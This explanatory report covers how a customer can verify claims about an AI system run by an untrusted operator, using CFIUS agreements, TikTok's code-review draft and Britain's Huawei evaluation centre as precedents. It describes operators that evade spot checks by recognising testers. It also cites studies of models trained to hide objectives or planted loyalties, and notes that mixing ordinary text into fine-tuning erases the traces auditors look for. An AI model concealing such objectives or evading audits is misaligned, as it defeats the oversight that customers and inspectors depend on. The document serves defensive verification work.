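# Verifying that an AI system run by an untrusted operator behaves as claimed

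## Investment reviews and the three claims to be verified

Most organisations that use an AI system do not run it themselves. Another company, the operator, runs it on its own machines and answers questions sent over a network. The operator also makes claims about the system, such as which model it is and what data went into it, and the customer usually has only the operator's word for them. Verifying such a claim means getting evidence for it that would hold up even if the operator were lying. The verifier is the party that wants this evidence, or someone acting for that party.

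This problem is new for AI, but it has existed for decades in ordinary software, factories and telephone networks. Governments have often faced it when a foreign company wanted to buy one of these. The contract terms they worked out in response, some good and some poor, are a natural place to start.

### How a security review works

In a foreign-investment security review, a government examines a foreign purchase of a domestic business, or of a stake in one, and decides whether it endangers national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975, conducts these reviews. The Treasury chairs it, and six other departments and two offices attached to the President are members. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 describes the steps. The companies file a notice, in most cases voluntarily. The Committee then has 45 days for a review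 and can take up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a danger that it cannot resolve, it may send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or order the buyer to sell. The Committee can also review completed deals that nobody reported to it.

When a deal poses a risk that conditions could reduce, the Committee can negotiate a national security agreement, a contract in which a company accepts conditions in return for the government allowing the investment. The conditions that CFIUS lists for 2025 include keeping certain equipment and operations in the United States, admitting only authorised people to certain systems, appointing a security officer whom the government approves, and paying for independent audits. Nippon Steel bought US Steel under such an agreement. According to the law firm Dechert's survey, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*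 (2026), one presidential order had prohibited the purchase, but another allowed it in June 2025 on condition of the agreement and a perpetual "golden share" that gives the US government a right of consent over specified matters.

Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act (text on GovInfo), the Committee may sign one of these contracts only if it first determines that the agreement resolves the security concern. In making that determination, it must consider whether the terms are reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way" and to enable effective monitoring.

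Few CFIUS reviews end in an agreement, and the share has recently fallen. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports that the Committee cleared 35 of 239 notices (about 15%) with conditions in 2023, and 16 of 209 (about 8%) in 2024. For 2025, CFIUS gives 15 notices, about 7%. At the end of 2025 the Committee was still monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, so at most about one in six got a visit. Current policy also favours concrete actions that a company can complete within a specified period over open-ended duties, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. That policy suits the sale of a sensitive business unit, but it suits an AI system badly, because the operator may change the system every few weeks, and last month's inspection is then weak evidence about today's version.

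Three kinds of condition matter most for what follows. Escrow means the company deposits a copy of its code or weights with a third party under agreed terms of access. Monitoring means an outside person or firm watches the company's compliance with the agreement and reports to the government. Localisation means data, machines or staff must stay within a given country.

### TikTok and the guarded door

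The law requires CFIUS, with few exceptions, to keep what companies tell it confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how an agreement took shape or why one failed. TikTok is the main case where they did, because the dispute ended up in court.

Beijing-based ByteDance bought the American-market app Musical.ly in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok in August 2018. CFIUS began asking questions in October 2019 and found two sets of proposed conditions insufficient, and on 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest the assets behind TikTok's US operations. ByteDance sued, then both sides asked the court to pause the case while they negotiated. On 23 August 2022 TikTok submitted its last draft of a national security agreement, under which the American software company Oracle would host the US platform and inspect its code. Officials rejected the draft on 6 March 2023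 because they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith and lacked the means to monitor it closely enough, according to the federal appeals court's summary in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II*. A law of 24 April 2024 then barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law (Sherman, 2026). The sale took the form of a joint venture, which TikTok announced on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9% (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, following a Justice Department opinion that the app was no longer a national security threat, as China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) reports.

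The safeguards changed little between the draft and the joint venture. *Five Takeaways from the TikTok Deal*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes the venture as "a facsimile" of the 2022 design, with Oracle again hosting the data and reviewing the code, but with an independent owner and without CFIUS oversight. ITIF concludes that the 2022 proposal was probably good enough. One could as easily conclude that the government never came to trust the checks and solved its problem by replacing the operator, which is not an option for a customer that wants to keep using an operator it distrusts.

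The best explanation of why the checks seemed inadequate is in a July 2024 declaration by David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division. In the declaration, which appears in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II of II*, he imagines a Chinese company that invests in a US business near a military base. CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the facility and require fences and an entrance booth where a trusted third party checks everyone's identification. It could then verify compliance using detailed logbooks and video of the entrance. For a business that holds sensitive information, it could restrict access to government-vetted people and audit the computer logs. Newman calls such conditions "bright-line" measures.

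He argues that no comparable line exists for a platform with more than 170 million American users. TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities would be "externally indistinguishable", and the data flows would be too large to sift. His clearest example is heating, a feature that lets TikTok employees manually push a chosen video into many users' feeds. Users cannot see that someone has heated a video. Heating has an ordinary commercial purpose but would also serve a propaganda campaign, so even a perfect reading of the code would not show which purpose staff were using it for.

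Newman's comparison illustrates two properties that make a condition easy to check. A breach looks different from compliance, since a person either walked through the door or did not, and the relevant events are few enough to examine, since there is only one door. But Newman was defending a law in court and chose examples that suited his case. A guard can take a bribe, and a logbook can be false.

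Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, disputes the conclusion in the same volume. He argues that reviewers should assume the owner is hostile and ask which routes to harm would stay open once the agreement was in force. Under the draft, TikTok's separate US security subsidiary would have controlled the recommendation engine inside Oracle's cloud, and the subsidiary and Oracle would also have audited any promotion of videos outside the engine. If ByteDance cannot reach the controls, nobody has to distinguish its good uses of them from its bad ones. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the claim that ByteDance could not reach the controls, which somebody would also have to verify.

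### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a foreign-owned company serves a language model to a ministry, whose officials use it to summarise tenders, compare bids and draft letters. The model runs in the company's data centre, and the ministry sees only the text that comes back. This example covers most of the questions that follow.

A language model works by repeated prediction. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text (a token, often a word or part of one), selects a token, adds it to the text and begins again. The computation uses a very large set of fixed numbers, the weights, which training produces and which determine how the model responds. The ministry's model has 70 billion of them (engineers also call them parameters). At two bytes each they take up

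70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes,

which fits on a cheap portable drive. No programmer chose these numbers one by one, and nobody can look at a stretch of them and read off what the model will do when an official asks about a bridge contract. In that respect they are quite unlike the lines of a program.

Training starts from roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights, usually with far less data, to make the model follow instructions, adopt a tone or learn a specialist subject. It can produce a new file of the same 140 gigabytes in which most numbers have changed very slightly. It can also produce a small add-on file, which the operator can attach to the original weights and remove at will. So "the model" may in practice be several nearly identical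 files that the operator can switch between in moments.

The serving stack is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer. The operator can put hidden instructions before each question, run filters that block questions or replace replies, and use a router to send different questions to different models. It also chooses the sampling settings, which control how random the selection of each token is. The official who asks for a summary gets the combined result and cannot tell from the summary how each part affected it.

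### Three claims

The company can make three claims to the ministry. The weights claim is that the weights in a particular file are the ones producing the answers. The training claim is that those weights were trained in the stated way, including the stated data and fine-tuning. The behaviour claim is that the system, in use, responds as the company has described. Each claim can be true while another is false, though people tend to treat them as one with phrases like "the model is what they say it is".

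A weights claim can be true while the behaviour claim is false. For example, the ministry may hold a copy of the 140-gigabyte file, and the company may run exactly that file, but with a hidden instruction to favour bidders from the company's home country whenever an official asks for a comparison. The ministry then doesn't get the impartial summaries the company promised. The harm comes from the instruction that the company's staff added, not from the weights that everyone inspected.

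The training claim can be true while the weights claim is false. The company might publish an accurate and complete account of how it trained the 70-billion-parameter model, but at busy hours answer questions with a compressed copy that stores each weight in half a byte. The copy needs 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the original needs at least two. Answering with a different model from the one claimed, or with an altered version of it, is called substitution.

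Finally, the behaviour claim can be true while the training claim is false. The company promised never to train on what officials type, but it has fine-tuned the model on six months of their questions. The answers are accurate and stay within every limit in the contract, so testing them reveals nothing wrong. The ministry's confidential information has still gone into the weights, and into whatever else the company's engineers built from the same records.

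The claims also differ in how closely they resemble a guarded door. Whether two files match has a clear answer, but whether a distant machine is actually running the matching file is a further question. The training claim concerns past events, so the verifier depends on records that the operator made. The behaviour claim is the most like Newman's platform, because a summary that favours one bidder may reflect a hidden instruction, or the bid may simply have been better. The claim also covers questions that no official has asked yet.

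### Three operators

The strength of evidence needed depends on the opponent. A cost-cutting operator cheats to save money and does not look for checks. It serves the compressed copy to everyone at busy hours, including the ministry's testers, so ordinary spot checks have a good chance of exposing it. An evading operator recognises checks and behaves well during them. It may notice that certain questions come from the testers' account or resemble a published test, and route those to the full model. A state-backed operator can do all of this with the support of a government that accepts large losses. It can spend months preparing a deception to use once, and it may not care what happens to the contract afterwards.

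That last difference matters because it affects whether the threat of detection deters cheating. Let G be what the operator gains by cheating, L what it loses if the ministry catches it, and p the probability of getting caught. Cheating pays only if G is greater than p × L. Suppose compression saves the company $1 million and exposure would cost it a contract worth $10 million. Cheating then loses money on average if the probability of detection is above 10%, so a fairly crude check is enough. But suppose a foreign government values one distorted procurement decision at $50 million and will cover the company's losses. Cheating then pays even if detection is certain. A check on such an operator has to stop the bad answer before anyone relies on it, because the prospect of being caught later won't deter the operator.

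US practice follows roughly this logic. Newman writes that the Defense Department makes agreements with foreign-owned contractors only where it judges that business incentives alone motivate the company, because such a company fears losing its profits from classified work. He adds that agents of the Chinese state would not fear monetary or criminal penalties, and that TikTok's American staff would not resist its demands. His judgement about the staff may be too sweeping, but a verifier seldom knows which kind of operator it faces, and an honest company can become a state-backed one on the day it receives an order it is forbidden to disclose.

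### Soundness

The ministry wants its checks to have what cryptographers call soundness. A check is sound if a false claim passes it only with small, known probability, whatever the operator tries within the powers that the analysis allows it. Someone must be able to derive that probability from how the check works. The fact that nobody has yet beaten a check doesn't establish it, and neither does a clean report from a site visit, though the visit may be useful.

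Suppose that the company substitutes another model in a fraction f of its answers. The ministry picks n answers at random and has some reliable means of telling whether the claimed weights produced each one. The company escapes only if all n happen to be genuine, which has probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If the operator cheats in 1% of answers and the ministry checks 300, the operator escapes detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is reasonably good protection against the cost-cutting operator, who has to cheat often to save money. A state-backed operator might need only one false answer in a million. The same 300 checks would miss that cheating 99.97% of the time, and the ministry would have to check about 3 million answers to bring the chance of escape back down to 5%.

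The formula also assumes that the company cannot tell which answers the ministry will pick until it has sent them. A company trying to evade the check would try to make this assumption false. If it can identify the picked answers in advance, it can make sure they are all genuine and pass with probability 1, whether the ministry checks 300 answers or 3 million.

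## Depositing and inspecting source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a file that a computer can run. A customer who wants to know what a program does would like to see the source code, but suppliers rarely hand it over, because anyone who has it can copy the product. The usual compromise is escrow, in which the supplier deposits the code with a third party. The term covers two different arrangements, only one of which helps much against a supplier that lies.

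### Two kinds of escrow

Commercial escrow protects a customer whose supplier disappears. Suppose a hospital uses a small firm's scheduling program to run its wards. Nobody else could repair the program without its source code, so the firm deposits the code with an escrow agent and updates the deposit with each release. If the firm closes or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the code to the hospital, which can hire someone else to maintain it. The agent may also test the deposit by checking that no files are missing, that they all open, and that the code compiles into a working program.

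Those tests show whether the hospital could carry on without the supplier, but not whether the program also sends patient records abroad. The agent doesn't check for that, and nobody outside the firm may do so until the code is released. A deceptive supplier can easily accept these terms, because the code won't be released while the supplier stays in business. It can also deposit a clean version and ship a different one, and the clean version will pass the agent's tests because it works. At most, the deposit gives the hospital evidence for later. If the hidden function is discovered in another way, its absence from the deposited code shows that the firm lied.

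In escrow for inspection, outside reviewers read the code from the start of the arrangement, looking for functions that the supplier would want to hide. The reviewers need skill, plenty of time, access that the supplier can't obstruct, and some way to link the code they read to the program that runs. TikTok's draft national security agreement of August 2022 describes such an arrangement in unusual detail.

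### The review in TikTok's draft agreement

Under the draft, whose text is in the Supreme Court's appendix, ByteDance would continue to write TikTok's code and keep the exclusive right to change it. Within 180 days of the agreement taking effect, it would have to open all of the code to Oracle in "transparency centers". These would be secure sites in the United States, with supporting ones allowed in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and at least one would have to be on Oracle's premises. The source code could not leave them. The deposit would also include documentation and anything else ByteDance used to define the platform's behaviour. The definition of the recommendation engine expressly included "statistical weights and parameters", so the negotiators had already classed trained numbers, which language models consist of, as source code.

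ByteDance had to supply a software bill of materials, a list of every component and its origin, with each version. Large programs borrow heavily from public libraries, and the list would help reviewers separate borrowed code from ByteDance's own. Oracle would check the list against the code, using digital signatures where it could.

Oracle would then have a further 180 days for the initial inspection. Its engineers would look for security weaknesses and malicious code, using whatever automated tools and human reading they thought necessary. The draft defined malicious code to include code that helps anyone get around the agreement. ByteDance could keep updating the code during the inspection, but Oracle could forbid an update that would delay it, and the inspection would not be complete until it covered the updates as well. If Oracle found what it believed to be malicious code, it would tell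 the government before telling ByteDance.

After that, reviewers could concentrate on changes. Oracle would hold a live mirror of ByteDance's code and could compare each new version with the last one it had examined. However, changes to the server software could go live up to 30 days before Oracle inspected them. A Source Code Inspector, an outside firm the government could object to, would make its own security assessment and report directly to the government. The companies would have to put the inspector's fees in escrow every year, which would make it harder for them to end an unwelcome review by withholding payment.

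Finally, only Oracle and TikTok's US subsidiary could compile and deploy the code. A supplier that does its own compiling can add something to the program that isn't in the source code reviewers read. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Oracle would build the app and deliver it to the app stores so that the code it had reviewed was the code that reached people's phones. If the reviewers asked for a change and ByteDance refused, Oracle could suspend users' access to the platform on two to four days' notice, unless the government or a security committee blocked the suspension.

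The company put parts of this into practice without a signed agreement. According to a TikTok timeline, Oracle began reviewing the app's code in August 2022, and TikTok told Maryland's legislature that no code would run in the secure environment unless Oracle had reviewed it.

### Two billion lines

The government thought the code was too large to review. In his declaration in the Supreme Court's appendix, Newman reports that ByteDance put TikTok's source code at 2 billion lines in 2022. He compares this with 10 million for Zoom and about 50 million for Windows. ByteDance changes the code constantly, and Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review it even if the changes stopped.

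Simkins, TikTok's expert, calls the comparison misleading. The figures for Zoom and Windows describe software that runs on a user's device, while TikTok's figure includes everything on its servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. He also thinks the organisation of the code and the share of it that comes from public sources matter more than its size. Reviewers run automated scans over everything, compare borrowed libraries with the public originals, and read selected portions by hand. They also run the finished program in a secure environment and watch what it does. Simkins says he set up reviews of systems at least as large when he represented the Justice Department on CFIUS.

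Calculating how much code an engineer can read shows what each side must have been assuming. An engineer who carefully reads 2,000 lines a day, a generous pace for someone looking for deliberate deception, and works every day of the year would read 730,000 lines in that year.

| Code to review | Time allowed | Lines per day | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform (2 billion lines) | 3 years | 1.8 million | about 900 |
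| Whole platform (2 billion lines) | 180 days | 11.1 million | about 5,600 |
| iPhone app (18.6 million lines) | 3 years | 17,000 | 8 or 9 |
| iPhone app (18.6 million lines) | 180 days | 103,000 | about 50 |

A team of 50 could read the app. Hiring even 900 people to read the platform seems implausible, let alone 5,600, so Oracle's estimate was presumably also based on machines doing most of the reading. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the code people can safely leave unread.

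Simkins's argument is strong where the danger is an honest mistake or an altered library, but weaker against a supplier that means to deceive. If nine lines in ten matched public libraries exactly and were set aside, reviewers would still have 200 million lines to get through. That is 1.1 million a day for 180 days, so scanners would have to check most of them. Scanners look for known patterns, and a hostile supplier can run the same scanners before making the deposit and rewrite whatever they flag. If people then read a random tenth of the remaining lines, they would miss a hidden function a few lines long about nine times in ten. The chance of missing it also depends on the supplier's skill at disguise, which nobody can quantify, so the review isn't sound in the cryptographic sense, which requires a bound on the chance that a deception passes.

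Source code review can be useful even though, as Newman correctly concludes, "perfect review would be an impossibility". The first review takes a lot of work, but later ones only have to cover what has changed. The supplier also runs the risk that reviewers will find any function it hides, so an imperfect review may be enough to keep a cost-cutting company honest.

The number is still cited, although the draft is defunct. In 2026, Senator Markey's office published letters about the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States, and the 2 billion lines are the first of three "serious issues" they raise about its source code review. In his *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS*, Markey (2026) also asked Oracle to say by 18 June whether its employees would review the code themselves or audit whether the joint venture had done so. An auditor who only confirms that a review took place learns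 very little about the code.

### Misuse of reviewed code

The government's second argument has nothing to do with size. Newman grants, for the sake of argument, that Oracle could check every line. From there his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The code includes features with a proper commercial use, such as heating, the tool for promoting chosen videos by hand.
2. The code fixes what the tool can do. It doesn't fix which videos staff will choose next month, or why.
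3. The same tool, working exactly as its programmers intended, would serve a propaganda campaign.
4. The results would look the same from outside. Suppose a foreign adversary invades a US ally, and videos attacking America's relationship with that ally fill people's feeds. They may be there because they are popular, because TikTok's curators find them newsworthy, or because the Chinese government asked for them.
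5. So a government that has reviewed all the code and watches the feeds still can't tell whether ByteDance is keeping the agreement.

Simkins replies that there is evidence beyond the code and the feeds. TikTok told CFIUS that every promotion campaign receives an identification number. Under the draft, the US subsidiary would have to approve each campaign before American users saw the videos. Oracle and the monitor would compare the promotion software and its data with TikTok's written policies and report any material inconsistency, and the government could call for an audit at any time. In his account, heating would resemble Newman's guarded door, because each use would need approval and leave a record.

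That is enough to refute the conclusion as Newman states it, because the government can now watch more than the feeds. But Newman's worry is about motive, and the records would show only who promoted which video and under what policy. If the policy lets staff promote newsworthy videos, a propaganda campaign made up of newsworthy videos complies with it. To detect the campaign, someone would have to notice a bias across many entries, say forty promoted videos that attack the ally and two that defend it.

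One clause of the draft provided that findings against the recommendation and promotion systems "shall not be based solely on outcome-based evidence", on the ground that machine learning naturally produces varied results. A lopsided set of videos could therefore have prompted questions but not established a breach by itself.

For the ministry with its tender summaries, the closest thing to heating is the hidden instruction. A reviewer would be right to pass the code that inserts it, since serving stacks normally include such code, but the text that the company inserts is what matters. A log of those texts would be more revealing than a log of heated videos, since the purpose of an instruction to favour home-country bidders is obvious. A careful company might instead tell the model to value experience with a type of bridge that only firms from its own country build, and an auditor would need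 to know about bridges to recognise the bias.

### Reading weights

If the ministry gets escrow for inspection, the company deposits its 140-gigabyte weights file along with the serving software, the hidden instructions, the filters, the routing rules and the sampling settings. The software is easier to inspect than the weights. A program that runs a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c (2023) is about 700 lines long. Commercial serving software is much longer because it has to be fast, but much of it is open source, so Simkins's method of comparing code with the public originals suits it well. The ministry's situation is nearly the reverse of TikTok's, with a manageable amount of code to read and a huge file of numbers that determines most of what the ministry cares about.

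Reviewers can't read that file the way they read code. A line of code does one identifiable thing, and its programmer usually gave the parts names, so a reviewer who finds a line that tests whether a bidder is foreign can follow what happens next. The weights have no such line, and a preference for home-country bidders might consist of slight adjustments to millions of numbers, each of which also affects answers about other subjects. Reading all 70 billion numbers at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and still wouldn't show how the model treats bidders.

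Comparison with a known original also helps less with weights than with source code, where the difference would be readable text. If the company fine-tuned a public model, reviewers can subtract the public model's weights from the company's, but the result may be another 70 billion numbers, most of them tiny. Reviewers could tell from these that the company changed something, but not what the change does.

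Simkins did not expect anyone to read the trained part of TikTok's system either. He writes that the review of the recommendation engine was meant to stop ByteDance or anyone else from covertly manipulating it once it was running in Oracle's cloud, not necessarily to establish how it makes decisions. The draft also required all training of the engine to happen there. The ministry is worse off because the company trained its model long before the deposit, so any preference may already be in the weights.

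Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a mixture of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a concept that people recognise, such as a city or a kind of programming error. Researchers can then trace which features led to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for one of Anthropic's commercial models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace explains only one answer to one prompt, while the ministry wants to know how the model would answer any question its officials might ask.

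*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is a better test of what an inspector could achieve. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated scoring used during its training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. This is encouraging for escrow, but searching the training data was one of the ways the teams succeeded, and a deceptive operator is unlikely to deposit an accurate copy of that data.

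Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning is roughly like comparing a new version of a program with the last one reviewed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The difference often revealed the subject, even when the models were processing unrelated text. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces, and an operator that has read the paper can easily do the same.

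Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the ministry's in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent then tried to identify each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that asked the model many varied questions from outside. Stronger training against confession made the behaviours harder to find.

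An inspector who finds a planted preference in the weights has strong evidence against the company, but failing to find one is only weak evidence in its favour. For now, the ministry would probably learn more by running its copy of the model than by studying the weights.

### What a deposited copy still offers

Depositing a file gives the ministry a fixed reference and turns the company's vague promise about "the model" into a claim about one particular file. Checking whether another file matches it bit for bit takes no expert judgement. If the company says in June that its model hasn't changed since January, the ministry has the January model to compare against. To investigate a suspicious summary, the ministry can give the deposited copy the same tender documents, with the deposited instructions and settings, and run it a thousand times to allow for the randomness in how the model selects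 tokens. If the copy never favours the bidder that the summary favoured, something outside the deposit probably affected the answer. Proving that the company runs the deposited file from day to day takes separate evidence.

Weights are slightly more convenient than source code in this respect. Source code has to be compiled, which is why the TikTok draft set careful terms for who did the compiling. Weights are already in the form the machine uses, so a third party can simply load the file.

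The other benefit is that the ministry can test the model on its own machines, asking whatever it likes without the company learning what it asked. When the ministry tests the company's live service, the company sees the questions, and an evading operator may recognise the tester and behave well. Once the ministry has the chips to run the model, only its budget limits how many questions it can ask.

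The ministry needs to run many tests because the bias it fears may be small. Suppose it takes real pairs of competing bids, has the model choose between them, then swaps the two bidders' home countries and has it choose again. Suppose also that, by chance, the swap helps the company's home country in 3% of pairs and hurts it in another 3%, and that a planted preference raises the first figure to 5%. In 100 pairs, the ministry would expect the swap to help two more times than it hurts, but that difference ordinarily varies by about three through chance, so the result would not look unusual. In 10,000 pairs, the expected difference is 200 and the random variation only about 28, so the preference would be unmistakable. Such a test can still miss a hidden trigger, an input that sets off the bad behaviour, if the testers never happen to use it.

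The company will object that its most valuable asset, the model's weights, fits on a portable drive. Under the draft agreement, reviewers would inspect the code in a room that the code never leaves, and the same would work for weights. The draft also let ByteDance keep monitoring equipment in the transparency centers to protect its intellectual property, provided that this did not compromise the confidentiality of Oracle's inspection. That condition would matter much more for a language model, because a company that can see the test questions knows what the ministry is looking for and can train its next version to pass. The company should be able to check what leaves the room without seeing what the testers type.

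The ministry would also have to refuse the clause on outcome-based evidence, under which test results from 10,000 pairs of bids could not establish a breach. Its reviewers will mostly have test results, whereas TikTok's reviewers could at least have pointed to a line of code.

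## Matching the inspected copy to the running system

An inspection gives evidence about the copy the inspectors examined. But the ministry's officials get their summaries from whatever the company is running that day in its own data centre. Correspondence means that the two are the same, so what the inspectors learned about the copy also holds for the running system.

Inspectors of ordinary software also need to confirm that the copy they inspected matches the running system, and engineers have developed methods for this. Britain spent about ten years applying them to Huawei's telephone equipment, and the officials in charge published unusually frank accounts of how it went.

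### Compiling the code again

A compiler turns source code into a file called a binary. Binaries are very hard for people to read, so inspectors read the source code and then need to know whether the binary in use came from it. The obvious test is to compile the source again and compare the result with the binary in use.

The test often fails even when the supplier is honest. Many compilers write the date or a folder name into the binary, and some process the parts of a program in a different order each time. Two builds of the same source code can then differ in thousands of places, and an inspector can't easily tell whether any of them is a hidden function.

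A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The programmers fix the version of every tool, remove the dates and control the order of the steps, so that anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. After that, any mismatch needs an explanation. Without reproducible builds, an unaltered binary fails to match just as a doctored one does, so the inspector learns almost nothing from the comparison.

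### Thompson's compiler

Even an exact match leaves a gap, which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The compiler is itself a program, and somebody had to compile it. Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
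2. Change the compiler again, so that when it recognises its own source code it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. Compile this version once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

All the source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still has both tricks and passes them on to every new version of itself. An inspector could read every line, rebuild the login program and find that it matches the installed copy exactly, because the same corrupted compiler built both.

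In 2005, the software engineer David A. Wheeler proposed the best-known reply, which is to check one compiler with another. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler from a different supplier. The result is a new compiler that should behave exactly like the suspect one, although its bytes will differ. The inspector then compiles the same source code twice more, once with the new compiler and once with the suspect one. The two outputs are identical unless the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick, in which case only the output it produced has the trick.

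The independent compiler only has to lack the same trick, even if it is untrustworthy in other ways. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which becomes less plausible with each additional compiler the inspector tries. But nobody can quantify that chance, and the method works only if each compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

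### Who ran Huawei's evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an arrangement between the British government and Huawei. Its engineers examined the Huawei products that British telephone companies used or planned to use. Huawei owned and funded the centre. In November 2020, Huawei moved it into a separate company it also owned, because US trade sanctions on Huawei's British subsidiary were making it hard for the centre to get testing tools.

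The government still had considerable control. The staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020, needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, a GCHQ official chaired the panel that interviewed candidates for a new director in 2015, and a Huawei executive sat on it. Huawei then ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

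The Oversight Board was set up in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and they never reported a major concern. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or the security of the centre's computers.

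The centre still depended on Huawei for what it inspected. In 2019, Huawei delivered 3 of 27 requested software packages late, and one of these delays held up a review. The director's authority over budgets and hiring came from a Huawei letter, which expired at the end of 2020 before Huawei had issued the next one.

### Ten years of binary equivalence

The centre's test of correspondence was "binary equivalence", which the Board's *Annual Report 2019* defines as building a product from source at the centre and getting a binary equivalent to the one Huawei's developers had released from China. The two binaries could differ as long as someone could explain the differences. The Board added that a match would establish only where the binary came from and would not show whether the code was secure.

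The centre first tried this in 2011 and could not do it because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only extracts of the source code, covering the features that British companies had bought. This should worry anyone who relies on a deposit. Huawei promised the full code and build environments in December 2016 and finished resending the code in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

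| Year of the work | Builds matched | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None; early work "shows promise" | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 1, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | Still 1, which no British company could install | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 8 | No overall improvement in product quality |

The first row is the most troubling because the Board gave its assurance before the basic checks were done. In May 2016, it told the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had done its job of assuring that the risks were under control. At that point, nobody had shown that the code the centre read was the code in the equipment, and much of the code had not arrived.

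The Board first used the phrase "limited assurance" in the 2018 report, citing the missing link between the source code and the binaries in use. Huawei and the centre had chosen four products for a trial and had got one, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. The Board expected the rest of Huawei's British products to follow by mid-2020. However, the telephone companies could not install the one successful version because it required other software versions that their networks lacked. By the end of 2018, the centre had not finished validating any of the other three products.

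The centre's engineers traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines contained source code left over from earlier jobs. Some tools gave different output on each run, or on machines that were set up differently. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. NCSC had first demanded better control of all this in 2010. When the centre reported many of the same faults in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings.

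By the end of 2019, the centre could check eight builds, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*. It completed 42 product evaluations in 2019. NCSC doubted that the progress would last, because each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a result of Huawei's normal process. Customers also ran different software, so the centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four telephone companies. Huawei offered no evidence that it sold the same product elsewhere. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* again reports eight builds and repeats Huawei's commitment to provide equivalence for all official releases sold to British carriers from December 2020.

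Thompson's argument applies here too, because the centre was asking Huawei for its build environments as well as its code. If a tool in one of those environments had been corrupt, a rebuild at Banbury would have reproduced the corruption and the binaries would have matched. The Board wanted the centre to examine the build environments partly for this reason, but using a compiler from another supplier would have been a stronger check.

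### What the engineers found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to telephone companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and messages that could crash a device. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, the engineers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, an open-source library for encrypting communications, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but its code still contained ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

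The same software also shows how source code can mislead a reader. Older functions for copying data between parts of memory don't check whether the data will fit, which attackers can exploit, so Huawei's own rules required safer ones. In some places, the source called a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere made the compiler use the unsafe function instead. NCSC concluded that some developers may have been "actively working to hide bad coding practice" rather than fixing it.

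In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. The telephone companies had to take what the Board calls extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other protections.

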